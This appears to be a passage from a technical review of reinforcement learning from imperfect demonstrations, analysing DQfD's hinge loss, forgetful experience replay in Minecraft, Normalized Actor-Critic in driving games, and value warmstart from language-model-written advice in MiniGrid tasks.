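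The exploration rate is deliberately low. Gao and colleagues used the same constant rate of 0.01 for their Q-learning baseline, to preserve what it had learned from the demonstrations. Frequent random actions would disrupt the good behavior a pre-trained learner already has. If it acted at random on one step in five, about five in six runs along an eight-step path would include a random action, and near water one such action can end the run. However, a low rate also preserves any bad habits learned from the demonstrations.

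Rare exploration alone would only delay the correction. Pre-training leaves the long branch's estimate at 0.478 and pushes the short branch's down to −0.322, an impossible value in a game with no negative rewards. If the hinge loss is then switched off and each try of the short branch closes a tenth of the remaining distance to 0.729, the short branch overtakes the long one after 14 tries, or about 5,600 visits to the fork. Replaying stored experience would reduce the number of visits needed. If the hinge loss stays on, the estimates settle with the long branch still higher, and more visits don't correct the error.

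This complicates the comparison between DQfD and NAC. NAC chooses actions with probabilities that rise with their estimated values, so it may try a slightly lower-valued action much more often than DQfD does. The two methods so differ in how they explore as well as in whether they imitate. A cleaner test would be to pre-train DQfD as usual and then remove only the hinge loss. According to the calculation, this learner would eventually find the short path, though perhaps after a very long time.

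The calculation also suggests why DQfD could outplay its demonstrator in *Breakout* but not here. The learner could move on to positions without labels in *Breakout*, but in the gridworld it passes the same labelled fork on every run.

### How the error spreads

The wrong estimates also affect decisions elsewhere, because TD learning uses them to compute targets for earlier states. In the third row of the table, the long branch has an estimate of 0.978. If the learner is one step before the fork, in a location the demonstrator never visited, its target for walking to the fork is 0.9 × 0.978 = 0.880, although the best play from there is worth only 0.656.

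Now suppose this location also has a three-step route to the goal, worth 0.81. No hinge loss applies here, and the learner may know this route's value exactly. It still walks to the fork, because it values that move at 0.880, and then takes the long branch. The path it follows is worth 0.43, about half the value of the three-step route.

When exploration is rare, the distortion is mostly in the other direction. The estimate for the long branch is nearly correct at 0.481, but the estimate for the short branch is far too low. The location before the fork then gets a target of 0.433 instead of 0.656, so the learner may avoid an area that contains a good route.

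The calculation simplifies in several ways, and not all of them favour the same conclusion:

- Fixed targets assume that the learner already knows what lies beyond the fork. In practice, its first step onto the short branch may have a target of zero, and it has to reach the goal and carry the reward back before the target approaches 0.729. Correction is therefore harder than the calculation suggests.
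- The branches are one-way, so the demonstration contains a single mistake. In an open grid, a learner one step along the long branch could turn back and reach the goal in 5 steps instead of 7, which makes the next recorded action wrong too.
- DQfD's ten-step loss is missing. Both branches are shorter than ten steps, so including it would double the evidence for each. With λ = 1 and the other weights also doubled from 1, the estimates become 0.479 for the short branch and 0.728 for the long one, and the mistake survives.
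- Each action has its own value, as in Gao and colleagues' table. A neural network also adjusts its values for similar states, so experience at other forks could help to correct the mistake or reinforce it.

Gao and colleagues' experiment shows which path each method ended on, so it supports the direction of the argument but can't confirm the thresholds.

### Forgetting the demonstrations

With an imitation weight of 1 and evidence of 1 for the long branch, no amount of exploring the short branch corrects the mistake. Correcting it takes either about four times as much evidence for both branches or a weaker hinge loss. Lowering the imitation weight weakens the hinge loss, and sampling demonstrations less often has a similar effect because the loss applies only to sampled demonstrations.

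Slightly reducing the share of demonstrations does not help much. Suppose λ is 1, the learner tries the short branch once in 400 visits, and demonstrations make up a share ρ of the samples at the fork. The hinge loss then has an effective weight of ρ, and the evidence for the short branch has a weight of (1 − ρ)/400. The learner corrects the mistake only once ρ falls below about 1 in 800. When ρ is 0.1, the right-hand side of the condition is still about 22, far above the value gap of 0.251.

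A team in a Minecraft competition found this remedy through practice. *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2020) describes the task, which was to obtain a diamond in the full game from 64-by-64-pixel images. The learner first had to collect wood, make tools, and mine stone and iron. Entrants received a large set of human recordings, and the organisers retrained each final submission from scratch with at most 8 million frames of play, or about 110 hours.

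*Hierarchical Deep Q-Network from Imperfect Demonstrations in Minecraft* (Skrynnik, Staroverov and colleagues, 2019) describes the winning team's learner, which had ten actions. Human players could turn the camera by any angle and press several keys at once, so the team used a fixed order of rules to translate each human action into the nearest equivalent. When a player turned right by 10 degrees, looked up by 5 and ran forward, the rules labeled the action as turning right by 5 degrees and attacking, which is wrong even though the player may have made no mistake.

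Noise in the demonstrations kept the learner from improving past a certain level. The team therefore stored demonstrations separately from the learner's own experience and reduced their share of each training batch as practice went on. Their first submission, trained on recordings alone, scored 20.72. The second let the part of the system that chops trees practise in the game, and scored 55.08. The third used five times as many pre-training steps and scored 61.61. Milani and colleagues report that the runner-up scored 42.41 with policies trained entirely on human recordings, and that no team obtained a diamond.

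Skrynnik, Staroverov and colleagues (2020), in *Forgetful Experience Replay in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations*, turned the idea into a general method, ForgER. It keeps DQfD's losses, including a hinge loss with a weight of 1, but changes what training samples. In episode *k* of practice, the share of demonstrations in a batch is

$$\rho_k = 1 - \min\left(1, \frac{k}{d}\right)$$

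where *d* is the episode at which forgetting is complete. With d = 50 and a batch of 32, training uses 16 demonstrations per batch in episode 25 and none from episode 50 onwards.

The fork calculation implies that if the share of demonstrations falls linearly, it stays too high until almost the end, so improvement should come late. Skrynnik and colleagues saw this pattern in Lunar Lander, a simple spacecraft-landing game. They compared versions of DQfD that held the share at one half, cut it to zero right after pre-training, or lowered it gradually over 500 or 2,500 episodes. With good demonstrations, scores improved significantly only after training stopped using them. Scores dipped briefly as the share became small, then rose well above the demonstrator's. This result is consistent with the calculation but doesn't prove it, because the Lunar Lander agent uses a neural network and makes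 many decisions.

The same experiment shows why discarding demonstrations at once can be a mistake. Good demonstrations guided the learner early in its practice, and forgetting them too soon brought no benefit. When the demonstrations ended in crashes, faster forgetting was better. DQfD gained more from mediocre demonstrations than from good ones, which Skrynnik and colleagues attribute to the wider range of states the mediocre ones covered, but gradual forgetting still outperformed DQfD.

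Treechop, a tree-chopping task, gives more direct evidence about wrong labels. The learner earns 1 for each log, up to 64. ForgER scored 62 and DQfD 49. Skrynnik and colleagues also compared two translations of the human actions, a crude one into seven learner actions and a better one into ten. Forgetting helped with the crude translation but made little difference with the better one, compared with a constant share of one tenth. This is what we would expect if forgetting works by removing the influence of wrong labels.

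The published version, *Forgetful experience replay in hierarchical reinforcement learning from expert demonstrations* (Skrynnik, Staroverov and colleagues, 2021), adds a test of each loss. Without the hinge loss, the learner on Treechop, where every log earns a reward, did noticeably worse during pre-training and shortly afterwards, but ended up better than ForgER with d = 50. This suggests that even forgetting over 50 episodes may have been too slow for this task.

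Skrynnik and colleagues ran three systems for 1,000 episodes each on the full diamond task. The table shows in how many episodes each system reached selected items. ForgER extracted the order of subtasks from a recording automatically, while ForgER++ used an order the researchers had modified.

| Item | Competition winner | ForgER | ForgER++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 859 | 882 | 867 |
| Cobblestone | 687 | 730 | 779 |
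| Iron ore | 96 | 109 | 231 |
| Iron pickaxe | 12 | 43 | 83 |
| Diamond | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mean reward | 57.7 | 74.1 | 104.3 |

These results are weaker evidence for forgetting than they appear, because the competition winner already used it. ForgER's other changes include training each subtask on extra data from the others, and the difference between ForgER and ForgER++ comes from the modified subtasks. The single diamond was the first in the competition's environment, but newer systems do far better. *EviCraft*, by Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), tests language-model agents that call ready-made tools for actions such as mining. Even when those tools can use only what the agent has seen, the strongest agent reaches a diamond in 72% of runs.

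Forgetting discards correct labels along with wrong ones. Hester and colleagues argue that a learner must keep using expert data after pre-training, because in the hardest Atari games the recordings become more useful as it reaches new screens. If the learner hardly ever finds a reward there, it has little else to learn from. Skrynnik and colleagues also found that on simple control tasks with low-scoring demonstrations, the forgetting method ForgER did worse than Policy Optimization with Demonstrations, which uses demonstrations to guide exploration.

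The result also depends on *d*, and the right value depends on the quality of the demonstrations. Skrynnik and colleagues recommend setting *d* low when the demonstrations are known to have problems, and otherwise watching the learning curves. They left automatic adjustment to future work. *Reinforcement Learning via Implicit Imitation Guidance*, a 2025 paper on using demonstrations to direct exploration, suggests switching the guidance off once recent episodes reach a chosen success rate. *EaDex* (2026), a system for training robot hands, reduces the weights of its imitation rewards as the policy gets better at making contact with objects. Across nine tasks, with the same demonstrations and training budget, the average success rate was 23.5% with fixed weights and 36.5% with falling weights.

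## Driving games: demonstrations corrupted on purpose

Hester and colleagues concluded from their Atari tests that a supervised loss is "critical to good performance". Normalized Actor-Critic (NAC), the method that found the shorter path in the gridworld, doesn't use one. Gao and colleagues train it on demonstrations and then on its own experience, with the same reinforcement objective in both phases. NAC treats a recorded action only as an example of what happened when someone took it, and uses the recorded reward to evaluate the action.

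Gao and colleagues tested NAC on two driving games, in some cases after deliberately replacing a large share of the demonstrator's actions with terrible ones. Because NAC has no imitation loss, it first has to deal with the problem that led DQfD to adopt one. The recordings contain only one action for most states, so they provide no evidence about the others.

### Soft values

NAC builds on *maximum entropy* reinforcement learning, which gives the learner a bonus for varying its actions. The entropy H of a policy in a given state is zero if the policy always picks the same action, and log n if it picks among n actions equally often. The learner maximises the discounted sum of r + αH, where r is the reward and α sets the size of the bonus. Gao and colleagues used α = 0.1.

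With this objective, the action values determine both the value of a state and the policy:

$$V(s) = \alpha \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}, \qquad \pi(a \mid s) = e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\alpha}$$

V is the *soft value* of the state. The log-sum-exp takes the value of the best action and adds a small bonus when other actions are nearly as good. If two actions are worth 2 and 1, the soft value is 2.00. If both are worth 2, it is 2.07. The policy picks an action worth 0.1 less than the best one 37% as often as the best one. It picks an action worth 1 less about once for every 22,000 times it picks the best.

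A single network that outputs action values therefore supplies both the policy (the actor) and the state value (the critic).

### The extra term in the gradient

The closest relative of NAC is *soft Q-learning*, which is Q-learning with the soft value in place of the maximum. Its target for a recorded step is y = r + γV(s′), and training moves the network against the gradient

$$g_{soft} = \nabla Q(s,a)\,\big(Q(s,a) - y\big)$$

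This changes the value of the recorded action and, in a table, nothing else.

NAC starts from the policy gradient instead, which multiplies ∇ log π(a | s) by a measure of how well the action turned out. Three steps lead to its update:

1. Since log π equals (Q − V)/α, its gradient is (∇Q − ∇V)/α. Making an action more probable means raising its value relative to the value of the whole state.
2. The policy gradient measures the outcome as y minus a baseline, and Gao and colleagues choose V(s) as the baseline. The entropy bonus subtracts a further Q − V, which leaves y − Q.
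3. Dropping the constant 1/α and reversing the sign, so that training again moves against the gradient, gives

$$g_{actor} = \big(\nabla Q(s,a) - \nabla V(s)\big)\big(Q(s,a) - y\big)$$

The only difference from soft Q-learning is −∇V(s). V depends on every action's value, in proportion to the action's probability, so this term also changes the values of actions that nobody took. NAC adds a second gradient for the critic:

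$$g_{critic} = \nabla V(s)\,\big(V(s) - \hat V(s)\big)$$

Here V̂(s) is the average target over the policy's actions plus the entropy bonus.

Suppose a car can accelerate or brake, the network assigns each action a value of 1, and the demonstrator accelerated. The table shows the values after one update with a step size of 0.1, first for a good outcome (a target of 2) and then for a bad one (a target of 0).

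| Update | Accelerate, good outcome | Brake, good outcome | Accelerate, bad outcome | Brake, bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Q-learning | 1.10 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| NAC, actor term only | 1.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| NAC, critic term only | 1.05 | 1.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| NAC, both terms | 1.10 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The actor term lowers the value of braking after a good outcome and raises it after a bad one, even though the recording contains no braking. Gao and colleagues call this normalisation and use it to explain why NAC can learn from demonstrations and tolerate bad ones. Unlike the hinge loss, the actor term stops changing the values once the recorded action's estimate matches its target, so it doesn't keep a wrong action's value above a better one's.

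In this example, however, the critic term cancels the normalisation exactly, so the full NAC update is the same as soft Q-learning's. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) explains that the critic term sets the overall level of the action values, which a policy gradient can't do because adding the same constant to every action value leaves the policy unchanged. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, prove that the policy-gradient and critic terms together equal the soft Q-learning gradient on average, provided the actions come from the learner's own policy. NAC can therefore differ from soft Q-learning only on data that the learner's own policy didn't generate, such as demonstrations.

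A short calculation shows what the difference is. It assumes that the recorded action's target also stands in for the average target in V̂, since the recording has no other. Adding the two terms then gives

$$g_{NAC} = g_{soft} + \nabla V(s)\,\big(\bar Q(s) - Q(s,a)\big)$$

where Q̄(s) is the average of the network's own estimates over the actions its policy would pick. If the learner expects more from its own choice than from the recorded action, the additional term lowers the values of the actions it favours.

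This addresses the problem in the *Breakout* example, where the recorded action, staying still, had a correct estimate of 2, and the untried move left had an estimate of 5 with no data behind it. Soft Q-learning changes neither estimate, because the recorded action already matches its target. NAC lowers the value of moving left from 5 to 4.7 in one step of size 0.1, and keeps lowering it until the two actions are about level.

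DQfD's hinge loss assumes that untried actions are worse, so it pushed the same value down to 1.2 or below. NAC only removes moving left's unsupported advantage in the estimates. The policy then picks each action about half the time, so if moving left is really worth 3, the agent will soon learn this. But if an untried action starts with a low estimate, NAC leaves it low, and the policy will rarely try that action. The calculation also treats each value as a separate table entry, whereas the driving agents use a neural network, in which changing one value affects others.

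### Leaving out the importance weights

The policy gradient formula assumes that the learner chose the actions. When a demonstrator chose them instead, the standard correction is *importance weighting*, which multiplies each recorded step by π(a | s)/μ(a | s), where μ is the demonstrator's probability of taking that action. If the demonstrator took an action half the time and the learner would take it one time in a hundred, the step counts for a fiftieth of its normal weight. Gao and colleagues tried this with the weights capped at 10 and found that it consistently made NAC worse, even when they trained only on demonstrations, and the final version does not use importance weighting.

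They suggest that the weights add more noise to the gradient than the reduction in bias justifies. The equivalence result suggests another possible reason. With exact weights, the average update would be the same as if the learner had chosen the actions itself, and the term that separates NAC from soft Q-learning, which did badly on demonstrations in the same experiments, would vanish.

Either way, the choice weakens the paper's claim that NAC can learn "without bias" from low-quality demonstrations because it is a well-defined reinforcement learning algorithm. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the version they recommend isn't a proper policy gradient on demonstration data, and its bias appears to be useful.

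After pre-training, NAC also stops using the demonstrations and samples only from its own experience, while DQfD keeps both the demonstrations and the hinge loss. When NAC does better during the interaction phase, the cause could be the missing imitation loss, the missing demonstrations, or both. Comparisons in which both methods train only on demonstrations are a cleaner test of the loss's effect.

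### Torcs and Grand Theft Auto V

Most of the experiments use Torcs, an open-source racing game. The car drives around a two-lane oval, and the learner receives the last four screens in greyscale and picks one of nine combinations of steering and throttle five times a second. The reward for an undamaged car is

$$(\cos\theta - \sin\theta - d)\times \text{speed}$$

where θ is the angle between the car and the road, and d is the distance from the lane's centre as a fraction of its width. A damaged car receives −10 instead. At a speed of 20, a car driving straight down the middle of its lane earns 20 per step. At the same speed, a car that is 10 degrees off line and a fifth of a lane from the centre earns 12.2.

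Grand Theft Auto V adds traffic, buildings and bridges. The learner sees colour images, picks one of seven actions six times a second, and gets the same reward. The game runs slowly, so Gao and colleagues compared only NAC and DQfD on it.

The standard demonstrations are 300,000 transitions from an agent already trained with Q-learning. In Torcs, that is about 17 hours of driving. The agent took a random action on 1% of steps so that its runs would vary.

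To make imperfect demonstrations, Gao and colleagues let the trained agent drive in Torcs and forced it to take the action it valued least on 30%, 50% or 80% of steps. They did this during the drive rather than by editing the recordings afterwards, so every error also changed what came next. Only about one second in six contains no deliberate error at the 30% rate, and about one in 3,000 at the 80% rate.

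Three non-experts also provided human demonstrations by playing Torcs with the arrow keys for three hours each. This gave about 150,000 transitions, of which 4,500 were set aside to monitor training. The human data is more varied than the agent's, and the driving improves as the players get used to the game.

When practice follows behaviour cloning in these tests, Q-learning starts with the clone's outputs as its action values. Gao and colleagues report the driving results only as learning curves. The curves and their descriptions support the following rankings but not precise margins.

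| Test | NAC | DQfD | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torcs, 300,000 transitions, demonstrations only | Best | Below NAC | Below NAC, though it learns well |
| The same, followed by practice | Best, and quickest to its peak | Similar pattern, lower scores | Large drop when practice starts |
| Grand Theft Auto V, both phases | Better | Worse | Not tested |
| Torcs, 30%, 50% and 80% worst actions | Best | Heavily affected | Most affected |
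| Torcs, human players | Slower at first, best in the end | Early lead, then overtaken | Far behind both |
| Torcs, 10,000 transitions | About level | About level | About level |
| Torcs, speed-squared reward, demonstrations only | Best in the end | Severe decline | Below NAC |

The first row is the main evidence that an imitation loss isn't necessary. NAC and DQfD train on the same recordings and neither can practise, yet NAC drives better. Ordinary Q-learning fails completely on the same demonstrations, which fits the argument that recorded rewards alone don't give untried actions realistic values.

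Behaviour cloning's performance drops at the start of practice because cross-entropy training only teaches the network to rank the recorded action first, not to estimate the actions' true values. The outputs might be 3 and 0 for two actions whose true values are 40 and 39. Q-learning then has to change both numbers drastically, which can easily destroy the correct ranking. Zhang and colleagues saw the same sharp drop on Atari games when a learner pre-trained by cloning switched to reinforcement learning alone.

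DQfD's early lead on the human data is expected with an imitation loss, because copying is a quick way to learn roughly sensible driving. To explain why it then falls behind, Gao and colleagues suggest that the hinge loss may do harm when demonstrations are suboptimal, and they also describe DQfD as overfitting. These are different problems, because a learner can overfit even perfect demonstrations by memorising the recorded actions on particular images instead of learning how to drive. More data could fix overfitting without any change to the loss.

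DQfD and behaviour cloning performed worse even when only 30% of the actions in the corruption test were the worst ones, and the trained agent's usual choice was still the most common label. As with the inconsistent operators in the robot example, a learner that recognised repeated situations and always took the majority action would ignore the errors. These methods probably didn't because the same image rarely appears twice, so a large network can fit each bad label separately.

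NAC's advantage shrinks with fewer demonstrations. With 10,000 transitions, or about half an hour of driving, it does no better than the methods with an imitation loss, and its large advantage appears only at 300,000. NAC has to learn from rewards which actions are good, while an imitation loss assumes that the demonstrated ones are. That assumption helps when data is scarce and the demonstrator is competent.

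The last row tests a cruder reward, the square of the car's speed in any direction. The two cars in the earlier example, one centred and one drifting, would now both earn 400 per step. The learner has to discover that leaving the road or hitting something will slow it down later. The damage to DQfD here may come partly from the scale of the reward, since a fixed imitation weight has less effect when rewards are larger, as in the fork calculation. With TD errors in the hundreds, the hinge loss could become negligible, leaving something close to Q-learning on recordings alone. Gao and colleagues do not report adjusting the imitation weight to the new reward, so this test doesn't show that an imitation loss has to fail with such a reward.

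### How robust is NAC?

The corrupted demonstrations are a severe test for a method that copies actions, but they may be easy for one that learns from rewards. The agent's lowest-valued action is usually a blatant mistake that soon shows up in the recorded rewards. The dataset also contains the agent's normal choice in similar situations, so NAC gets evidence about both a good action and a bad one in roughly the same state, which good demonstrations lack. The errors also push the car into awkward positions from which the agent tries to recover, so the recordings cover more of the track.

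Human mistakes are often less informative. A cautious player may brake too early at every bend, so the recordings contain no example of the better choice, and each mistake reduces the reward only slightly. The learner can't use rewards to correct this until it practises. The same limitation kept NAC on the longer path in the gridworld until it could explore. The human-player test is closer to this situation, and NAC's advantage took longer to appear there. But Gao and colleagues did not measure how many of the players' actions were wrong, so we can't tell from that test how NAC's performance changes with the rate of human error.

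NAC's tolerance of bad actions also depends on having a reward for every recorded step. If the recording doesn't include a penalty for swerving, NAC can't identify the swerve as a mistake. Rewards are easy to obtain in Torcs because the game provides the car's speed, angle, lane position and damage. Zhang and colleagues argue that demonstrations for real applications such as driving will probably lack rewards, because a suitable reward function is hard to define.

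Their own method pre-trains soft Q-learning on demonstrations that contain no rewards. It assumes that the demonstrator collects more total reward than the current learner, and corrects the action values whenever they imply otherwise. This is a weaker assumption than DQfD's, because a demonstrator can make many mistakes and still outscore a beginner. However, the learner has to practise during pre-training, because that is its only source of reward information. On the four Atari games, pre-training lasted between 200,000 and 1,000,000 steps. NAC can finish pre-training before it takes any action, which matters for a real car because early mistakes are dangerous.

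Gao and colleagues ran all the baselines themselves, and their version of DQfD may be weaker than the original. They describe it as combining a hinge loss, a TD loss and weight decay (L2 regularisation), and do not mention the ten-step loss, which contributed to the original's early scores. A stronger DQfD might have kept its early lead on the human data for longer.

Experiments by Chen and colleagues support part of Gao and colleagues' criticism of DQfD. On two simple control tasks, Acrobot and Lunar Lander, they found that DQfD's scores dropped at the start of practice, and concluded that it first had to unlearn habits copied from imperfect experts. On Lunar Lander, two versions of DQfD needed 500,000 and 402,500 steps. The corresponding versions of Chen and colleagues' own method, which requests demonstrations during practice, needed 205,000 and 47,500. Their method still uses a hinge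 loss, so the timing of demonstrations may matter as much as the loss.

An outside comparison is less favourable to NAC. *Goal-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration for Robotic Cloth Manipulation* (Tsurumine and Matsubara, 2022) tested NAC and DQfD on two simulated robot tasks, using demonstrations from a policy that was still learning and reached the goal only some of the time. Both methods received the task's rewards. The paper's own method received no task rewards and learned from the demonstrations and from labels marking which recorded states were goals.

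On the first task, where a two-jointed arm must reach two targets in turn, the new method came close to both NAC and DQfD. On the second, picking up a block and putting it down elsewhere, it beat NAC, whose performance also dipped midway through training. Tsurumine and Matsubara blame NAC's entropy bonus. A method that encourages varied choices among the robot's 18 actions will often spoil a good run by picking up or releasing the block at the wrong moment. They do not report a similar failure for DQfD. Like Gao and colleagues, they present their results as curves, and they average theirs over five runs.

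This doesn't contradict the driving results, because the conditions were very different. Tsurumine and Matsubara used five recorded runs of 30 steps, or 150 transitions. In Torcs, NAC only matched the methods with an imitation loss even when it had 10,000 transitions. The entropy bonus may well have hurt NAC in Tsurumine and Matsubara's experiment, but NAC also had far less reward information to learn from there.

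## Key-and-door tasks: demonstrations written by a language model

The driving demonstrations came from people and from an agent that had already mastered the game, and neither is easy to obtain. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations*, Kadkol and Wong (2026) had a language model write the demonstrator instead.

The tasks are small gridworlds from MiniGrid. In Unlock, the agent has to find a key and open a locked door. In UnlockPickup, it must also pick up a box in the room behind the door. The only reward comes at the end of a successful run. A DQN without help scored close to zero on UnlockPickup throughout training.

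The language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, writes a policy as a list of rules in RLang, a programming language for giving a reinforcement learner partial knowledge of its task. The rules for Unlock, in order of priority, are to walk through an open door, open a closed one, pick up a key directly ahead, head for a visible key, head for a visible door, and otherwise follow the wall. Kadkol and Wong call such a policy *advice*, and its runs are the demonstrations.

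The researchers describe the human effort as effectively zero, which is a slight understatement, because they watched each policy run and described its failures to the language model until the policy worked. The simplest task needed no corrections, and the longest needed about six. Some of the generated policies alternated between the same few actions or walked in a closed loop.

### Copying actions or valuing states

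Kadkol and Wong used the advice to prepare a DQN in two ways. One of them, *direct warmstart*, trains the action values only on successful runs, with equally weighted one-step and ten-step TD losses. It has no imitation loss, but the agent still learns to copy the advice.

The selection of successful runs probably explains this. If a run ends with a reward of 0.9 and γ = 0.99, the action taken ten steps before the last one gets a value of about 0.81. If the network's starting values are near zero, the values of actions that weren't taken mostly stay low, so the recorded action has the highest value. An aimless step in a lucky run also gets a high value, because each wasted step reduces the value by only 1%.

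*Value warmstart* discards the advice's choice of actions:

1. Train a clone of the advice on 200 runs.
2. Let the clone act for another 200 runs, and train a network to predict the discounted reward V(s) that it collects from each state.
3. Start the DQN with Q(s, a) = V(s) for every action a.

All actions in a state then have the same value, so the agent has no initial preference, but it quickly acquires one. Suppose its current state has a value of 0.5, a step towards the door leads to a state with a value of 0.6, and a step away leads to one with a value of 0.4. The TD targets for the two steps are 0.99 × 0.6 = 0.594 and 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396. After trying each step once, the agent values the step towards the door above 0.5 and the step away below 0.5, long before it has reached the box. If every value had started at zero, both targets would be zero.

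These starting values have the same effect as an extra reward for progress. Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that adding a function Φ(s) to every initial action value produces the same updates as adding

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward at each step. In the example, the extra rewards are 0.094 for the step forward and −0.104 for the step back. Ng, Harada and Russell had shown in 1999 that rewards of this form leave the optimal policy unchanged. Bad estimates of V can therefore slow the agent down, but they don't change which policy is best. A hinge loss that stays on during practice offers no such guarantee.

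Wiewiora's proof covers tabular Q-learning, for two learners that go through the same experiences. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for the equivalence "unrealistically strict". Kadkol and Wong use a neural network, where updating the value of one state also changes the values of others, so the proof explains why value warmstart might work but doesn't guarantee that it will.

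A poor demonstrator can still supply useful state values. Suppose a corridor has a box five squares from the entrance, and a clone steps forwards or backwards at random, except at the entrance, where it always steps forwards. If reaching the box is worth 1, discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step, the clone's value is 0.79 at the entrance and 0.92 on the square next to the box. These values are too low, since walking straight to the box from the entrance would be worth 0.95. But they rise with each square closer to the box, so they show which direction to go even though the clone moves at random.

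### Replacing one sub-skill at a time

Kadkol and Wong first tested direct warmstart with hand-written advice of three qualities, called Bad, Good and Best. On the two simpler tasks, all three led to similar scores within a million steps. On UnlockPickup, the agent with Bad advice levelled off near 0.1, while the other two agents started at 0.3 to 0.4 and kept improving. But the three sets of advice differ in many ways at once, so we can't tell from this test which flaw in the Bad advice lowered the score.

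For a controlled test, they split a working policy for UnlockPickup into eight sub-skills and chose five to damage. Replacing one or two of these five with random actions gives 5 policies with one damaged sub-skill and 10 with two. The damage always affects the same part of the task, unlike the worst-action corruption in the driving experiments, which occurred at random moments.

The scores need some interpretation. Farama Foundation's *Unlock Pickup*, which documents a version of the task, gives the reward for success as

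$$1 - 0.9 \times \frac{\text{steps taken}}{\text{steps allowed}}$$

and the reward for failure as 0. A policy that always succeeds and averages 0.88 uses about 13% of its allowed steps. An average of 0.2 could mean that it always succeeds but takes 89% of the allowed steps, or that it succeeds at normal speed in about 23% of runs.

| Sub-skill replaced by random actions | Score of the damaged advice | Agent trained with value warmstart |
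|---|---|---|
| Picking up the key | About 0.88 | About 0.9 within 0.5 million steps |
| Opening the door | About 0.88 | About 0.9 within 0.5 million steps |
| Walking to the door | About 0.56 | Similar, after a short delay |
| Walking to the box | About 0.2 | Comparable only near the end of training |

Random actions next to the key or the door do little harm. The agent has only seven actions to choose from, so it picks the right one fairly soon, and a wrong one usually wastes only a step or two. But walking to a distant object takes a series of suitable moves. Random movement does far more harm on the way to the box than on the way to the door.

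The number of errors would therefore be a poor predictor of the outcome. Most agents whose advice had two damaged sub-skills reached high scores within 1 to 1.5 million steps, sooner than the agent whose only damaged sub-skill was walking to the box. The slowest agent with two damaged sub-skills had faulty advice on walking to the door and walking to the box. Its score levelled off at about 0.6, and results varied widely between runs.

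Value warmstart also has less to learn from when the clone is worse at finding the box. If the clone rarely reaches the box, most of its state values are close to zero and nearly equal. Wiewiora notes that when initial values are too low, a learner may need a number of steps exponential in the size of the problem to first find a goal.

Research on robot arms supports the idea that it matters where an error occurs. *Where Small Mistakes Matter* (Ciftci, Kang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a small, deliberately harmful change to the demonstrated action at each moment raises the risk of failure. When a robot stacks cubes, the critical moments come just before it grasps or places a cube, while errors during the approach are easy to correct. The pattern is reversed in MiniGrid, where the approach is the hard part and handling the object tolerates more error.

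The difference is that the agent can more easily undo a mistake in MiniGrid. A slightly misaligned gripper can ruin a grasp, whereas a wrong action beside a MiniGrid key usually leaves the key where it was. Ciftci and colleagues also trained clones with more weight on critical moments. Average success over four simulated tasks rose from 48.5% to 61.5%, although peg insertion did not improve. In *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022) show theoretically that learning from recorded rewards can beat cloning, even on expert data, when only a few states require the expert's exact action.

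### The collapse after direct warmstart

Agents given a direct warmstart from the same damaged advice mostly began with high scores, because they already reproduced the advice. Their scores then fell to nearly zero between 0.5 and 1 million steps. By 2 million steps, agents with one damaged sub-skill had recovered to only 0.4 to 0.7. Most agents with two damaged sub-skills ended in a similar range, but the one with random key pickup and random walking to the box reached only about 0.2.

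Kadkol and Wong attribute the collapse to practice overwriting the copied behaviour before the agent has learned to make up for the damaged sub-skill. This can't fully explain the collapse, because it also happened with advice that scored 0.88, which left little to make up for. Those agents took the longest to collapse, but after 2 million steps they were doing worse than the rules they had started from.

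This kind of collapse also happens in other systems, even when the training data is good. Wang, White and White (2025), in *Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation*, pre-trained policies for simulated walking robots on near-optimal data and saw performance drop severely when fine-tuning began. On one robot, better initial policies had larger drops.

They illustrate one possible cause with a toy example. As in the *Breakout* case, the network overvalues something that the recordings don't cover, but in this example it is a whole state. Once the agent tries an action that leads to that state, it switches to that action and does badly until it corrects the estimate. Direct warmstart is vulnerable to this problem because successful runs omit many states that an exploring agent reaches.

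The advice also guides the agent's exploration, and the timing of the collapse suggests that losing this guidance is a further cause. Half of the agent's steps are exploratory at first, and the share falls to 5%, apparently over the first fifth of training, or 400,000 steps. The replay buffer holds 100,000 transitions, so by step 500,000, roughly when the low point begins, it contains nothing from the period of heavier guidance. Agents with a value warmstart use the same settings and don't collapse, so the loss of guidance can't cause the collapse by itself, but it may expose a weakness in the copied values.

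Agents warmstarted directly with the hand-written Good and Best advice improved throughout training on the same task instead of collapsing. That advice relied only on what the agent could see around it, while the advice in the damage study also used ready-made functions for checking positions and walking to a target. The two experiments therefore differ in more than the quality of the advice, so the cause of the collapse is uncertain.

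### Is it safer to learn states than actions?

Learning which states are promising (value warmstart) worked better than copying actions (direct warmstart). With one damaged sub-skill, value warmstart reached about 0.9 on most variants, against 0.4 to 0.7 for direct warmstart. Value warmstart also showed no collapse in performance, but its agent has no initial preference among actions, so it starts near zero and has no good behaviour to lose. An operator who needs acceptable performance from the first day might still prefer direct warmstart.

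The two methods also learn from different data. Direct warmstart uses only successful runs, while the state values come from all of the clone's runs, including failures. To isolate the effect of preferring certain actions, one could start with direct warmstart's values and give every action in a state the highest value found in that state. If the collapse disappeared, the copied preferences would be the cause.

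*Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (Dong, Polonsky and colleagues, 2026) found little or no benefit from pre-training action values on six robot-arm tasks. The pre-trained values described the demonstrator's policy rather than the better policy the agent was learning through practice. Value warmstart has the same mismatch, since V describes a flawed clone. But the robot-arm agents already had a good pre-trained policy. The MiniGrid agent starts without one, so even rough values may help it.

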